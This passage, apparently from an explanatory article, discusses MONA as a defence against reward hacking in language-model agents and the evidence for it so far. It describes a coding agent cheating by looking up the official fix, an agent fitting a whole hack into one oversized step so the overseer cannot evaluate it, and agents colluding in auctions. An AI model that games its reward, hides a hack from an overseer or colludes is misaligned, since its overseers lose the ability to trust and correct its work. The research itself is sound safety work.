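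An overseer who forecasts wrongly can also reward bad long-term plans. Filan recounts a 2020 argument by Richard Ngo in which an AI is writing a book, and a human approves of the first paragraph after imagining how the rest will go. If the human wrongly imagines a good book, the approval rewards the opening of a bad one. Similarly, an overseer could approve of a coding agent looking up the official fix if they consider only whether that step will help repair the bug. To reject the step, they have to know that it counts as cheating.

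To limit single-step hacks, Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to make each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. A turn in which the agent runs one command may be small enough, but one in which it runs a script of several hundred lines may be too large, and the agent could then fit an entire hack into one step.

### No test on long agent tasks

The DeepMind team didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. It advised developers to monitor for hacking first, and wrote in one reply to readers that there wasn't much serious reward hacking at the time. The Qwen Team's unmonitored run shows that this judgement is out of date.

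The evidence on MONA has grown much less. The team had tried more realistic tasks but found it very hard to get any multi-step RL working with language models, and its core members then moved on to other work. Another experiment, in which two agents bid against each other in repeated auctions, was inconclusive because agents trained with ordinary RL never settled on the collusion the researchers expected. Heath's work on the camera game appears to be the only later experiment. As of December 2026, no one has published a measurement of how often a language-model agent trained with MONA hacks its reward, or how often it succeeds, on a task of twenty turns or more.
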